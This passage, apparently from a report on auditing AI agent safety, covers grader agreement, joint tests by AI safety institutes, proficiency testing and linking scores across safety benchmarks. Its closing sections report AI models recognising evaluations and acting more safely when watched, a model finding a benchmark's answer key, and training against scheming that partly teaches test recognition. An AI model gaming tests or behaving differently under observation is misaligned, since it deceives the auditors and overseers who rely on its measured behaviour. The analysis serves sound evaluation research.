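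Capability scores can depend on the harness too. Suppose a model's developer supplies software that helps the model keep track of long tasks. The model scores 60 percent on a test in a plain harness that works the same way for every model, and 90 percent in a harness with the developer's software. The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but a buyer who will use the developer's software learns more from the higher one. Similarly, A and B should test the purchasing agent in a common harness if they want to check each other's results, and in the company's own harness if they want to predict how the agent will behave there.

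### Different graders and different evidence

The SABER study also includes a test labelled "cross-auditor reproducibility". Three people independently sorted 100 finished runs into six outcomes, such as safe completion or refusal after the harm was done. Their agreement was 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the simpler question of whether a run was harmful, agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. These results are good evidence about the grading rules, but they don't show that three organisations would get the same violation rate, because nobody ran the agents again.

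Agreement on grades also doesn't guarantee agreement on tiers. Naik and colleagues had panels of three judge models repeat their AgentStripes assessments. When a new panel saw the same files, 27 of 30 releases kept their level. In another comparison, the selection of files changed for most of the releases, and only 11 of 22 kept their level. That is a kappa of 0.09, hardly better than chance. (The panel changed in both comparisons, so a new panel alone cannot explain the difference.)

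The individual ratings looked much more stable. Agreement was 0.89 when the panels had the same files and 0.81 when they had different ones, on the scale used for these ratings, where 1 again means perfect agreement. But that calculation leaves out every capability that one panel rated and the other could not assess. Those gaps are what moves a release between levels, because a missing rating on a gate can keep the release at a lower level. Auditors who report how well their ratings agree should therefore also report how often they reached the same level, and how often one of them lacked the evidence to decide. The AgentStripes judges also came from a single model family, so they may share mistakes that repeating the assessments would not reveal.

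### The AI safety institutes' joint tests

Governments have come closest to having several auditors work on one test. Their AI safety institutes belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has published three joint testing exercises. One of the first two tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published in July 2025, was about agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands, one on fraud and data leaks and the other on cybersecurity.

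Singapore's institute led the fraud and leakage strand. It ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages and sent the records to the other institutes, which graded one to three languages each. Two judge models also graded all the records. France tried a different model and a different prompt for the judge, while South Korea varied the temperature and tested models of different sizes. Because one institute ran all the main tests, the strand measured differences between graders more than differences between auditors. It also could not fully separate differences between graders from differences between languages, because the institutes graded their own languages. Some annotators gave a pass or fail to unclear cases that others marked as impossible to assess.

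The larger model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 percent. The larger model did better in every language. These figures come from a single run of each task.

The better judge model disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the weaker one on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and both judges classified the request as harmless. But both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so an auditor can't correct a lenient judge by adding a fixed number of failures to every result.

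In the cybersecurity strand, institutes from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia did run the agents themselves. They tested two open-source models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from InterCode, starting from the same settings with ten attempts per task. Each institute then varied different settings. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate. A higher temperature lowered one model's success rate but not the other's, and neither changing the prompt nor removing one tool had a significant effect. One model reached its output limit in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped.

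Around half of the InterCode tasks had both successes and failures among their ten attempts, so two institutes that ran each task once could easily have recorded different results for the same AI model. The statistical model behind these findings has terms for the tokens, tools, prompts, temperature, benchmark and AI model, but none for the institute. If several institutes ran the same baseline in future, researchers could add a term for the institute and estimate σ_L directly.

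Seah and colleagues present the exercise as a study of methods, and many of their recommendations would reduce disagreement between auditors:

- Agree before the test on what counts as a pass for ambiguous tasks. For example, graders could not say whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.
- Try out the judge's instructions and define the pass and fail cases so that they do not overlap.
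- Make simulated tools behave like real ones. Agents often failed because they used normal GitHub search syntax that the simulated tool did not support.
- Keep the whole record of each episode, including the agent's reasoning, and report pass rates separately for each kind of scenario.

Singapore's and South Korea's institutes followed up by jointly testing agents on 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding, in which an agent might leak data without any attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) lists sharing expertise between the two institutes as one of its purposes.

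An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it alone. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's documented role in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to writing ten fraud tasks and their tools, but its documented roles do not include running models. Writing tasks contributes to the content of a test, but an institute that can only grade the transcripts another sends it cannot discover that the other's harness was faulty.

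### Checking the auditors

Laboratories that test blood or drinking water use proficiency tests to check whether their results are comparable. An organiser sends every laboratory the same sample, compares the results, and tells each one how far off it was. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers, including competence and impartiality, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics. Auditors of AI agents could do the same.

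The organiser would first fix the protocol by giving each auditor the same suite, harness, starting states, prober, judge and counting rules, as files with digests. Publishing all of them could help attackers, but the organiser can share them with the auditors in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something similar for research papers that claim a frontier model is safe. If public release is too risky, a confidential panel or approved independent auditors would see the test materials, and the public would get a summary of the methods and the reasons for the redactions.

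Next, the auditors need shared reference agents that do not change. An agent built on a model behind an online service is a poor choice because the provider may alter the model between A's test and B's. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem. The organiser can also write a scripted agent, with no language model, that pays the attacker in exactly 60 of 1,000 attacked episodes and handles the rest correctly. The organiser then knows that the true result is 6.0 percent, and the auditors' figures contain no sampling error.

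The samples should be blind, because auditors who know which agent is the reference may take more care with it than with a customer's. The organiser could send three agents under code names, two of them identical, and see whether an auditor gives the two identical agents the same result.

Each auditor then gets a z-score:

z = (x − x_pt) / σ_pt

Here x is the auditor's result, x_pt is the assigned value, and σ_pt is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A z-score with an absolute value of 2 or less is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more requires action.

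Suppose σ_pt is 1 percentage point. A reports 59 failures in 1,000 episodes, or 5.9 percent, which gives z = (5.9 − 6.0)/1 = −0.1. B reports 94 failures, or 9.4 percent, so its z-score is 3.4 and B has to find the cause. The organiser knows which 60 episodes were real failures and can break the figures down:

| | Real failures caught (of 60) | Harmless episodes wrongly flagged (of 940) | Reported rate | z-score |
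|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 50 | 9 | 5.9% | −0.1 |
| Auditor B | 57 | 37 | 9.4% | 3.4 |

B's judge treats too many honest changes of bank details as fraud. A's near-perfect z-score is partly luck, because its false alarms almost offset the ten frauds it missed. A company that fears fraud might well prefer B's judge. Proficiency tests for agent auditors should therefore score missed failures and false alarms separately.

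A scripted agent ignores what the prober writes, so it can test only the harness, the judge and the counting. To test the prober as well, the organiser needs a reference agent with a real model, which reintroduces sampling error. If each auditor runs 200 episodes and the true rate is 6 percent, about 18 percent of flawless auditors would get a result more than 2 points from the true rate and receive a warning. ISO 13528 advises keeping the error from repeated measurement below 0.3 × σ_pt, which in this example takes about 6,300 independent episodes per auditor. The organiser also has to establish the assigned value, for example by running 10,000 episodes itself, which would give a standard error of 0.24 points.

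If an auditor does badly, the organiser can locate the fault by giving it the work in stages. Grading finished transcripts tests only the auditor's judge, running a scripted agent also tests its harness, and running the full test also tests its prober. Estimating how much auditors differ is harder, because there are so few of them. With eight auditors, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of their results runs from about two thirds of the estimate to twice it.

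### The cost of an identical protocol

An organiser without a known true value often uses the median of the participants' results instead. This works badly if most of them share a fault. Suppose seven of eight auditors use the same judge model, which misses payments that the agent splits into small amounts. The eighth uses human reviewers, who notice them. The median will be too low, and the only auditor with the correct answer will get the worst z-score.

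Sharing tasks has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the choice of tasks contributes an error of 1.5 percentage points (as a standard deviation), and each auditor's own runs contribute 1 point. The two ways of organising the work then compare as follows:

| | Typical gap between A and B | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Separately drawn tasks | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |

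When A and B use the same tasks, their results agree more closely but are further from the truth. B's test still helps check whether A followed the protocol, but it adds little evidence about e-mails that neither auditor has tried, since the error with a single auditor would be 1.8 points.

Auditors who run the same tests will also all miss whatever those tests leave out. If the shared suite contains no frauds spread over several e-mails, no auditor will find that weakness, however carefully each one works. The company could ask A and B to run a common core of tests, so that those results can be compared directly, and to spend the rest of their budget on attacks of their own choice. They would report the two parts separately, because a difference in the second part may be due more to the attacks than to the auditors.

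## Comparing results from different test suites

Suppose A reports that agent X resisted 90 percent of the attacks in its suite, and B, with a suite of its own, reports that agent Y resisted 80 percent. These figures don't show which agent is safer. If each auditor had tested both agents, the results might have been:

| | A's suite | B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 90% | 60% |
| Agent Y | 97% | 80% |

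Y does better on both suites and looks worse only because B's e-mails are harder to resist. The published figures would be the same if X did better on both, for example if Y resisted 85 percent of A's attacks and X resisted 83 percent of B's.

Auditors can correct for a difference in difficulty if their suites share tasks or were run on some of the same agents, but they cannot correct for a difference in what the suites measure. For example, one suite might hide attacks in supplier e-mail, while another has an employee ask the agent to forge an invoice. An agent can be good at resisting the first and bad at resisting the second.

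### Four grades of linking

Exam boards have worked on this problem for decades. Their solution, called linking, puts scores from different tests on one scale through test-takers or questions that the tests share. The National Academies' *Coming to Terms* describes the aim as comparing one student's performance on one test with other students' performances on different tests. The US Congress had asked about a common scale for the country's school tests, and the National Academies committee concluded in 1999 that a single scale for all of them was not feasible. Mislevy had already warned in *Linking Educational Assessments* (1992) against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable.

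Mislevy, Robert Linn in a 1993 article, and later Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan in the standard textbook distinguished several grades of link. The National Academies note that the literature doesn't use the terms consistently, but the main grades are:

| Grade | What the two suites need | What the link permits |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | The same content and precision and similar difficulty, as in two versions written to one plan | Using either score in place of the other, even for a pass mark |
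| Calibration | The same ability, measured with different precision or at different levels of difficulty | Comparing abilities, with a separate margin of error for each suite |
| Projection | A correlation among agents like the ones in question | Predicting an agent's score on one suite from its score on the other |
| Moderation | A similar purpose | Treating two results as equivalent by convention |

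Auditor A could equate its spring and autumn suites if it wrote 800 e-mails to one plan and divided them at random between the two. It could also calibrate a quick test of 40 e-mails against the full suite of 400. Projection, a weaker link, predicts one result from another. *Linking and Equating Terminology* compares it to height and weight, since height helps predict weight but doesn't measure it. An auditor might predict how often an agent leaks data from how often it pays fraudsters. In moderation, the auditors match results that are equally rare among the agents they have tested, or a panel decides that 80 percent on Auditor B's suite deserves the same tier as 90 percent on Auditor A's. This may be a reasonable policy, but it is not evidence that the agents are equally safe.

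### The conditions for equating

Specialists in educational measurement usually list five conditions for treating two scores as interchangeable:

- The suites measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying quality. Resisting injected text and refusing a dishonest employee are different constructs.
- They are equally reliable, so that chance affects both scores to the same degree.
- The conversion is symmetric. If 80 on B's suite becomes 90 on A's, then 90 on A's has to become 80 on B's.
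- It makes no difference to any test-taker which suite it takes.
- The link is the same in every subgroup. A conversion that holds for agents built on one company's models has to hold for agents built on another's.

The fourth condition matters most when vendors choose their auditor. Suppose two suites are equally hard and both pass an agent if it fails at most 5 percent of episodes, but one suite has 60 episodes and the other 600. An agent with a true failure rate of 7 percent passes the shorter suite 39 percent of the time and the longer one about 3 percent of the time, so its vendor will want the shorter suite. An agent with a true failure rate of 3 percent passes the shorter suite 89 percent of the time and the longer one almost always.

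Exam boards check the fifth condition by recalculating the link for different groups of candidates. *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) is a collection of research on this condition alone. The obvious way to group agents is by the developer of their underlying model.

### A link through shared agents

Suppose ten agents have taken both auditor A's and auditor B's test suites, and each auditor has used item response theory to turn the results into ability scores. The ten agents' scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on A's suite, and a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on B's. Another agent has taken only B's suite and scored 0.5.

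That agent is 0.8 above B's mean, which is exactly one standard deviation. One standard deviation above A's mean is 0.2 + 1.0, so the converted score is 1.2. As a formula:

score on A's scale = 0.2 + (1.0 / 0.8) × (score on B's scale + 0.3)

The conversion is symmetric, because the same steps in reverse turn 1.2 back into 0.5.

The converted score has error from the link between the suites as well as error in the agent's own score. If the ten agents' scores on the two suites have a correlation of 0.9, and both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the link's 95 percent margin at this point on the scale is about 0.4 either way. To reduce that margin to 0.1, the auditors would need about 150 shared agents.

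Applying the formula to percentages is risky because it can produce scores above 100 percent. Suppose the shared agents average 85 percent on A's suite with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 percent on B's with a standard deviation of 15. An agent that resists 90 percent of B's attacks then gets a converted score of 105 percent. Ability scores have no ceiling, so they avoid this problem.

A and B could also link their suites by adding the same 20 attacks to both. According to the National Academies, a shared set like this, called an anchor test, must cover the same content as the tests it connects. If the 20 attacks are all crude, results on them can't show how A's subtle attacks compare with B's.

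### The formula always returns a number

Matching means and standard deviations converts B's scores to A's scale regardless of what the suites measure. The formula would still produce a converted score if B's "score" were the number of letters in each agent's name. The method is therefore only moderation, a weaker form of linking, until someone has shown that the conditions for a stronger link hold.

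A prediction, unlike the conversion, takes the correlation between the suites into account. For an agent that scores 0.5 on B's suite, the results are:

| Correlation between the suites | Converted score | Best prediction of A's score | 95% margin of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | ±0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | ±1.7 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | ±2.0 |

With a correlation of zero, B's result does not help predict A's, and the best guess is the shared agents' average score on A's suite. Predictions also fail the symmetry condition. With a correlation of 0.5, a score of 0.5 on B's suite predicts 0.7 on A's, but a score of 0.7 on A's predicts −0.1 on B's.

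The first thing to check is therefore the correlation between the two suites' scores, corrected for noise. Short suites give noisy scores, which lowers the correlation even if both suites measure the same ability. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two suites' reliabilities corrects for this. If the observed correlation is 0.6 and both suites have a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.75, which is still too far from 1 for suites that are supposed to measure the same thing.

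The auditors should also repeat the link in subgroups. Suppose five of the ten shared agents use one developer's models. The link from those five converts 0.5 to 1.6, while the link from the other five converts it to 0.8. With a correlation of 0.9, that gap is about twice its standard error. This is enough reason not to issue a certificate based on the link, though it doesn't prove the link is wrong. The auditors can also leave out one shared agent at a time, calculate the link from the rest, and see how well it predicts the missing agent's score.

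Finally, someone has to check whether a system can score well on a suite without the ability it is supposed to measure. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, did this for tests of whether a model notices danger in a photograph. In one test, pictures of unsafe scenes tended to be larger, and a rule that used only image size classified 82.3 percent of the cases correctly, which tied or beat six of seven commercial models. On a corrected set of cases, the rule did no better than chance. An auditor could link scores from the flawed version to another suite, and the linking formula would not reveal the flaw.

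### Eighteen models on three agent-safety suites

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether one agent-safety score can stand in for another when a developer chooses a model. They ran four suites on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

- R-Judge shows the model records of what other agents did and asks whether each one is unsafe.
- InjecAgent hides an attacker's instructions in the output of a tool.
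- AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps.
- AgentDojo also tests injected instructions, in a simulated workplace.

Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to compare it with the others. Eighteen completed the other three, and a different model came first on each. These are five of the 18, with 1 as the safest score:

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work avoided |
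|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and second to last on InjecAgent. Part of its AgentHarm score may reflect incompetence, because failed attempts at harmful tasks count as safe. Its InjecAgent score of 0.32 depends heavily on how invalid outputs are counted. The score covers only the 39 percent of its outputs that were valid. It would be 0.12 if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 0.74 if every one counted as safe.

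Rank correlation is 1 when two suites rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. It was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave values from −0.22 to 0.39 for R-Judge and AgentHarm. Too few test items can't be the main reason the correlations are low, since two halves of the same suite ranked the models almost identically.

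Wang and colleagues first compared R-Judge and AgentHarm on seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful work. The correlation disappeared when they used 18 models. In a quarter of random samples of seven from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, so auditors with seven agents in common could easily find a strong link or a strong conflict that isn't there.

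R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable answers. Using F1 to convert R-Judge results to another suite's scale would give this program a respectable score on that scale.

### Safety scores and task success

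Wang and colleagues examined whether safety scores merely reflect capability, which they measured as the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. For R-Judge, the answer depended on the metric. The rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for the F1 score but 0.16 for the share of harmless records recognised as harmless.

They also compared the safety scores with task success, measured on 40 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ²-bench. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with task success. Once they had adjusted for knowledge, the safety scores had no detectable relationship with it, but the intervals were very wide:

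| Safety score | Correlation with task success, adjusted for knowledge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, harmless records recognised | −0.09 | −0.62 to 0.41 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | −0.28 to 0.62 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | −0.79 to 0.23 |

The study tested so few models that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was about 0.62 or stronger. Its results are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one, so they don't show that the suites measure safety separately from capability.

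AgentHarm and a jailbreak test had the strongest relationship, with a correlation of 0.72 after the same adjustment (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so an auditor might hope to link them. But two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would have been −0.22 to 0.90.

### A possible reversed scale

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, made a similar comparison with 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.10, no better than chance.

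Li and colleagues' AgentDojo results deserve suspicion. They report that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the attacker in 100 percent of cases, while Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, was the safest at 40 percent. Yet the same three models resisted all 50 InjecAgent attacks, and Hu and colleagues measured attack success rates of zero for two of them on older injection suites. Li and colleagues nevertheless consider the 100 percent figures genuine.

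A reversed scale would explain this. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which is correct only if a security score of 1 means that the attack failed. With the usual correction for ties, their published table gives a W of about 0.2. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, which would mean the suites agree moderately well. Someone would have to rerun the test to find out whether the scale was reversed. Until then, the study is weak evidence that agent-safety suites disagree. Auditors can guard against such errors by running two scripted agents, one that obeys every instruction and one that does nothing, and checking that each scores at the expected end of the scale.

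The comparison is more convincing within AgentDojo. The models ranked in similar orders across four of its simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel agency, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. Suites that share a design may therefore be much easier to link than suites by different authors.

### Three abilities in eight chat-safety suites

More data is available for chat models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted ability scores for 192 models on eight safety suites, none of which tests agents. Among the 134 models with complete data, a single underlying "safety" ability explained 47 percent of the variation in scores and fitted poorly. Three abilities explained 77 percent, and the researchers labelled them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

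Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. These two suites are the best candidates for a link in this section, but predicting one score from the other would still give an error of almost half a standard deviation. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering requests that only look harmful, and its correlations with those two suites were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that do well on it tend to do badly on them. The formula for shared agents would still convert a high score on OR-Bench-Hard into a high score on HarmBench.

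A suite's stated purpose is not a reliable guide either. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet its scores grouped with those of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rather than those of HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their labels summarise statistical patterns and that nobody has validated the three abilities.

### Links between knowledge tests

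The links that researchers have built between language model tests mostly concern knowledge and reasoning. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed ATLAS, a system that picks the most informative questions for each model. To estimate the difficulty of thousands of questions, they divided each of five benchmarks into subsets of at least 100 questions and fitted each subset separately, which gave each subset its own scale. They could then put the subsets on one scale by matching means and standard deviations, as in the example with ten agents, because all of the more than 3,000 models had answered every question.

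The statistical model fitted acceptably on all five benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 5,600 questions, ATLAS needed only 41 of them to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.157. But the subsets came from the same benchmark, so they were likely to measure much the same thing, and thousands of shared test-takers made the link between them very precise. A and B come from different benchmarks and don't have thousands of test-takers in common.

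Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, linked 148 benchmarks using developers' published scores for 354 model versions, though only 10 percent of the possible scores existed. Their statistical method resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They tested it by withholding whole families of benchmarks and predicting how the AI models would rank on them. The rank correlation between predictions and results averaged 0.84, compared with 0.80 when they used only ten selected benchmarks. Simply averaging standardised scores reached 0.83, so the more complex method added little. The test covered only rankings, so it doesn't show that a score on one benchmark can be converted into an equivalent score on another.

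Even translating a test can break the link between its score scale and the original's. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 models on the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same general-knowledge questions in seven. All the models were small by current standards, with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The study aligned each language's scale with English using the quarter of questions whose difficulty varied least between languages, then checked the rest. On average, 48 percent of the mathematics problems and 32 percent of the knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder, relative to the others, after translation. The figure for knowledge questions in Swahili was 69 percent.

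The questions' discrimination carried over even less well than their difficulty. So if B translates A's e-mails into Swahili, it can't treat them all as shared tasks, but it can build the link only on the e-mails that behave most consistently, as Dhar and colleagues did.

Translation preserved the ranking of the models much better than it preserved the difficulty of the questions. The researchers selected half of the questions using data from one language. The typical correlation between the models' ranking on that half and their ranking on the full test in another language was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for general knowledge. Two auditors may therefore be able to agree on how several agents rank even if they cannot convert one auditor's scores into the other's.

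The evidence for comparing scores across test suites is much weaker for agent safety than for knowledge tests. Researchers have placed parts of one knowledge test on a common scale and predicted rankings on withheld benchmarks. In chat safety, they have found a few suites that seem similar enough to try linking. In agent safety, Wang and colleagues' rankings are evidence against linking the suites they tested, and none of these studies has converted a score from one agent-safety suite to another and checked the result.

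### Why ESG ratings disagree

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance issues. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six prominent agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted all the agencies' indicators into one common list of categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

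| Source of disagreement | Share | What it would mean for agent auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: agencies assess the same category differently | 56% | Both test for payment fraud, but with different e-mails, harnesses or judges |
| Scope: agencies include different categories | 38% | Only B tests for data leaks |
| Weight: agencies value the categories differently | 6% | A counts fraud as half the score and B as a quarter |

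The shares could be quite different for agent auditors, but the method would still work. If both auditors publish a score for each category, a buyer can remove the differences in weight by applying one set of weights to both, and the differences in scope by dropping every category that only one of them tested. Removing the differences in measurement requires more tests. If agent audits resemble ESG ratings, most of the disagreement comes from measurement, so arguing about weights will achieve little.

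Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the marks it gave the company in individual categories. A judge that knows which vendor built an agent could make the same mistake, so auditors should remove vendors' names from the records they grade.

Requiring every agency to use one method would make ESG ratings agree, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. A single compulsory test suite for agents carries the same risks. Berg notes that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome that could settle a dispute. Agent auditors have an advantage here because fraudulent payments can be measured. If companies reported their losses, auditors could eventually find out which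 suite predicts them better.

### When to convert, compare order or refuse

A buyer with results from two suites could proceed as follows:

1. Ask for the grade of every episode. If the auditors used the same tasks and differ only in how they count, the buyer can recalculate both results by one rule and needs no link. The original gap between 3 and 15 percent disappears this way.
2. Compare the definitions of the threat, the attacker's access and a failure. If they differ in substance, refuse to compare the scores and read them as answers to separate questions.
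3. Find agents that took both suites in the same version and harness. If there are none, refuse.
4. Calculate the correlation between the shared agents' scores. If it is not clearly positive, refuse.
5. Convert scores only if the correlation is above about 0.87, the point at which one score halves the uncertainty about the other, and the link stays stable across developers and predicts agents left out of the calculation. Otherwise, compare only the order.
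6. Report a converted score with the error of the link included, and don't use it for a pass mark unless the suites meet all five conditions for equating.

Few pairs of auditors will be able to convert between their scores. With ten shared agents, an observed correlation of 0.90 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.62 to 0.98, so it doesn't establish that the true correlation is above 0.87. An observed correlation of 0.95 would establish this if the auditors shared at least about 19 agents.

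Ranking two agents is simple if both took both suites. If one does clearly better on each, the buyer has good reason to prefer it, even if the suites use different scales. If each took a different suite, the buyer needs a third agent that took both. Suppose agent X does better than the third agent on auditor A's suite, and the third agent does better than agent Y on auditor B's. Then X is probably safer than Y, as long as the two suites rank agents in much the same order.

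Wang and colleagues' results show how combining rankings from different test suites can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than o3-mini on AgentHarm, and o3-mini scores higher than DeepSeek-V3 on InjecAgent. A buyer who combined these two rankings would conclude that Llama 3.1 8B is safer than DeepSeek-V3, even though Llama 3.1 8B resists 32 percent of attacks on InjecAgent and DeepSeek-V3 resists 76 percent.

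Retesting an agent often takes less testing than linking two suites. Running ten shared agents for 200 episodes on each suite takes 4,000 episodes and may still leave a margin of 0.4 on the converted score. Running Y on A's suite takes 299 independent episodes to certify a 1 percent limit on its failure rate if there are no failures, and the result needs no conversion. Linking makes more sense when a buyer wants to compare dozens of agents, or when nobody can retest an old agent because its model has gone offline.

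## How developers, agents, attackers and auditors can undermine a certificate

A certificate may determine whether the purchasing agent can spend $500 or $5,000 without approval. That gives the vendor a reason to tune the agent to the test, fraudsters a reason to look for attacks that the test missed, and an auditor who depends on vendors' fees a reason to grade leniently. The agent may also behave differently when it detects a test. Each of these problems has countermeasures, but most make different auditors' results harder to compare.

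### Developers who tune to the test

Suppose A publishes a suite of 299 poisoned e-mails, and the agent's true failure rate is 2 percent. The vendor runs the suite in private, finds that the agent falls for six, and adds a line to the prompt for each. The agent then passes all 299, and A certifies it at a limit of 1 percent. Against e-mails that A didn't write, it still fails about 2 percent of the time. With 299 new e-mails, it would have had a 0.2 percent chance of passing.

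The vendor can get a similar result without patching anything. Suppose it tries ten prompts, and the agent has a true failure rate of 1 percent with each but falls for different e-mails. Each prompt has a 5 percent chance of a clean run, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten will have a clean run. If the vendor submits the agent with that prompt and the agent behaves consistently, it will pass again. The vendor may sincerely believe that it has found the safest prompt.

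Training can have the same effect less visibly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models against scheming. This reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may come from recognising tests. Deckenbach and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), suggest that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them act more safely even when they never mention a test. An agent with web access may also find a published test's answers for itself. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found the answer key to BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research.

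Auditors can counter this by keeping tasks secret. A could publish 299 e-mails and hold back another 299 written to the same plan. The patched agent would fail on none of the public e-mails and about six of the secret ones. Chance alone would produce such a gap only about 3 percent of the time.

Secret tasks don't stay secret for long, however, if the agent runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can log every e-mail that A sends. Suppose A draws 299 e-mails at random from a pool of 3,000 for each test. After five tests, the vendor has seen about 41 percent of the pool. If it patches all the failures it saw, a true failure rate of 2 percent will show up as about 1.2 percent in the sixth test. To prevent this, A would have to retire each e-mail after one use, which means writing about 1,200 new ones a year for quarterly tests.

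This makes auditors' results harder to compare. If A and B each write their own secret e-mails, they no longer run the same test. In the earlier example, drawing tasks separately raised the typical gap between their results from 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The auditors could share one secret pool of e-mails, but each new auditor who joins could leak it, and outsiders can't check a result based on e-mails they have never seen.

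As a compromise, the auditors could replace a quarter of the pool every three months and publish the retired e-mails, so that outsiders can at least check old results. The remaining e-mails can link the old version of the suite to the new one. The auditors should calculate that link from frozen reference agents, not from vendors' agents, because an agent patched against the old e-mails would make the new ones look harder than they are.

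### Agents that recognise the test

An inbox that contains only paper orders and requests to change bank details doesn't look like a real company's inbox. If the agent detects this and becomes more careful, A measures a safer agent than the company will get. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to recognise a test. Developers typically measure it for their system cards (the reports they publish with new models) by having a judge model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

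The results vary widely. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported such remarks in roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' answers in chat with their behaviour when they control simulated robots, models appeared to suspect a test in 19 percent of single-turn episodes and 6 percent of robot-control episodes. These figures cover only hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, and most of the apparent suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests, but warns that such counts are a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

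*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output so often referred to being tested that the results were unreliable.

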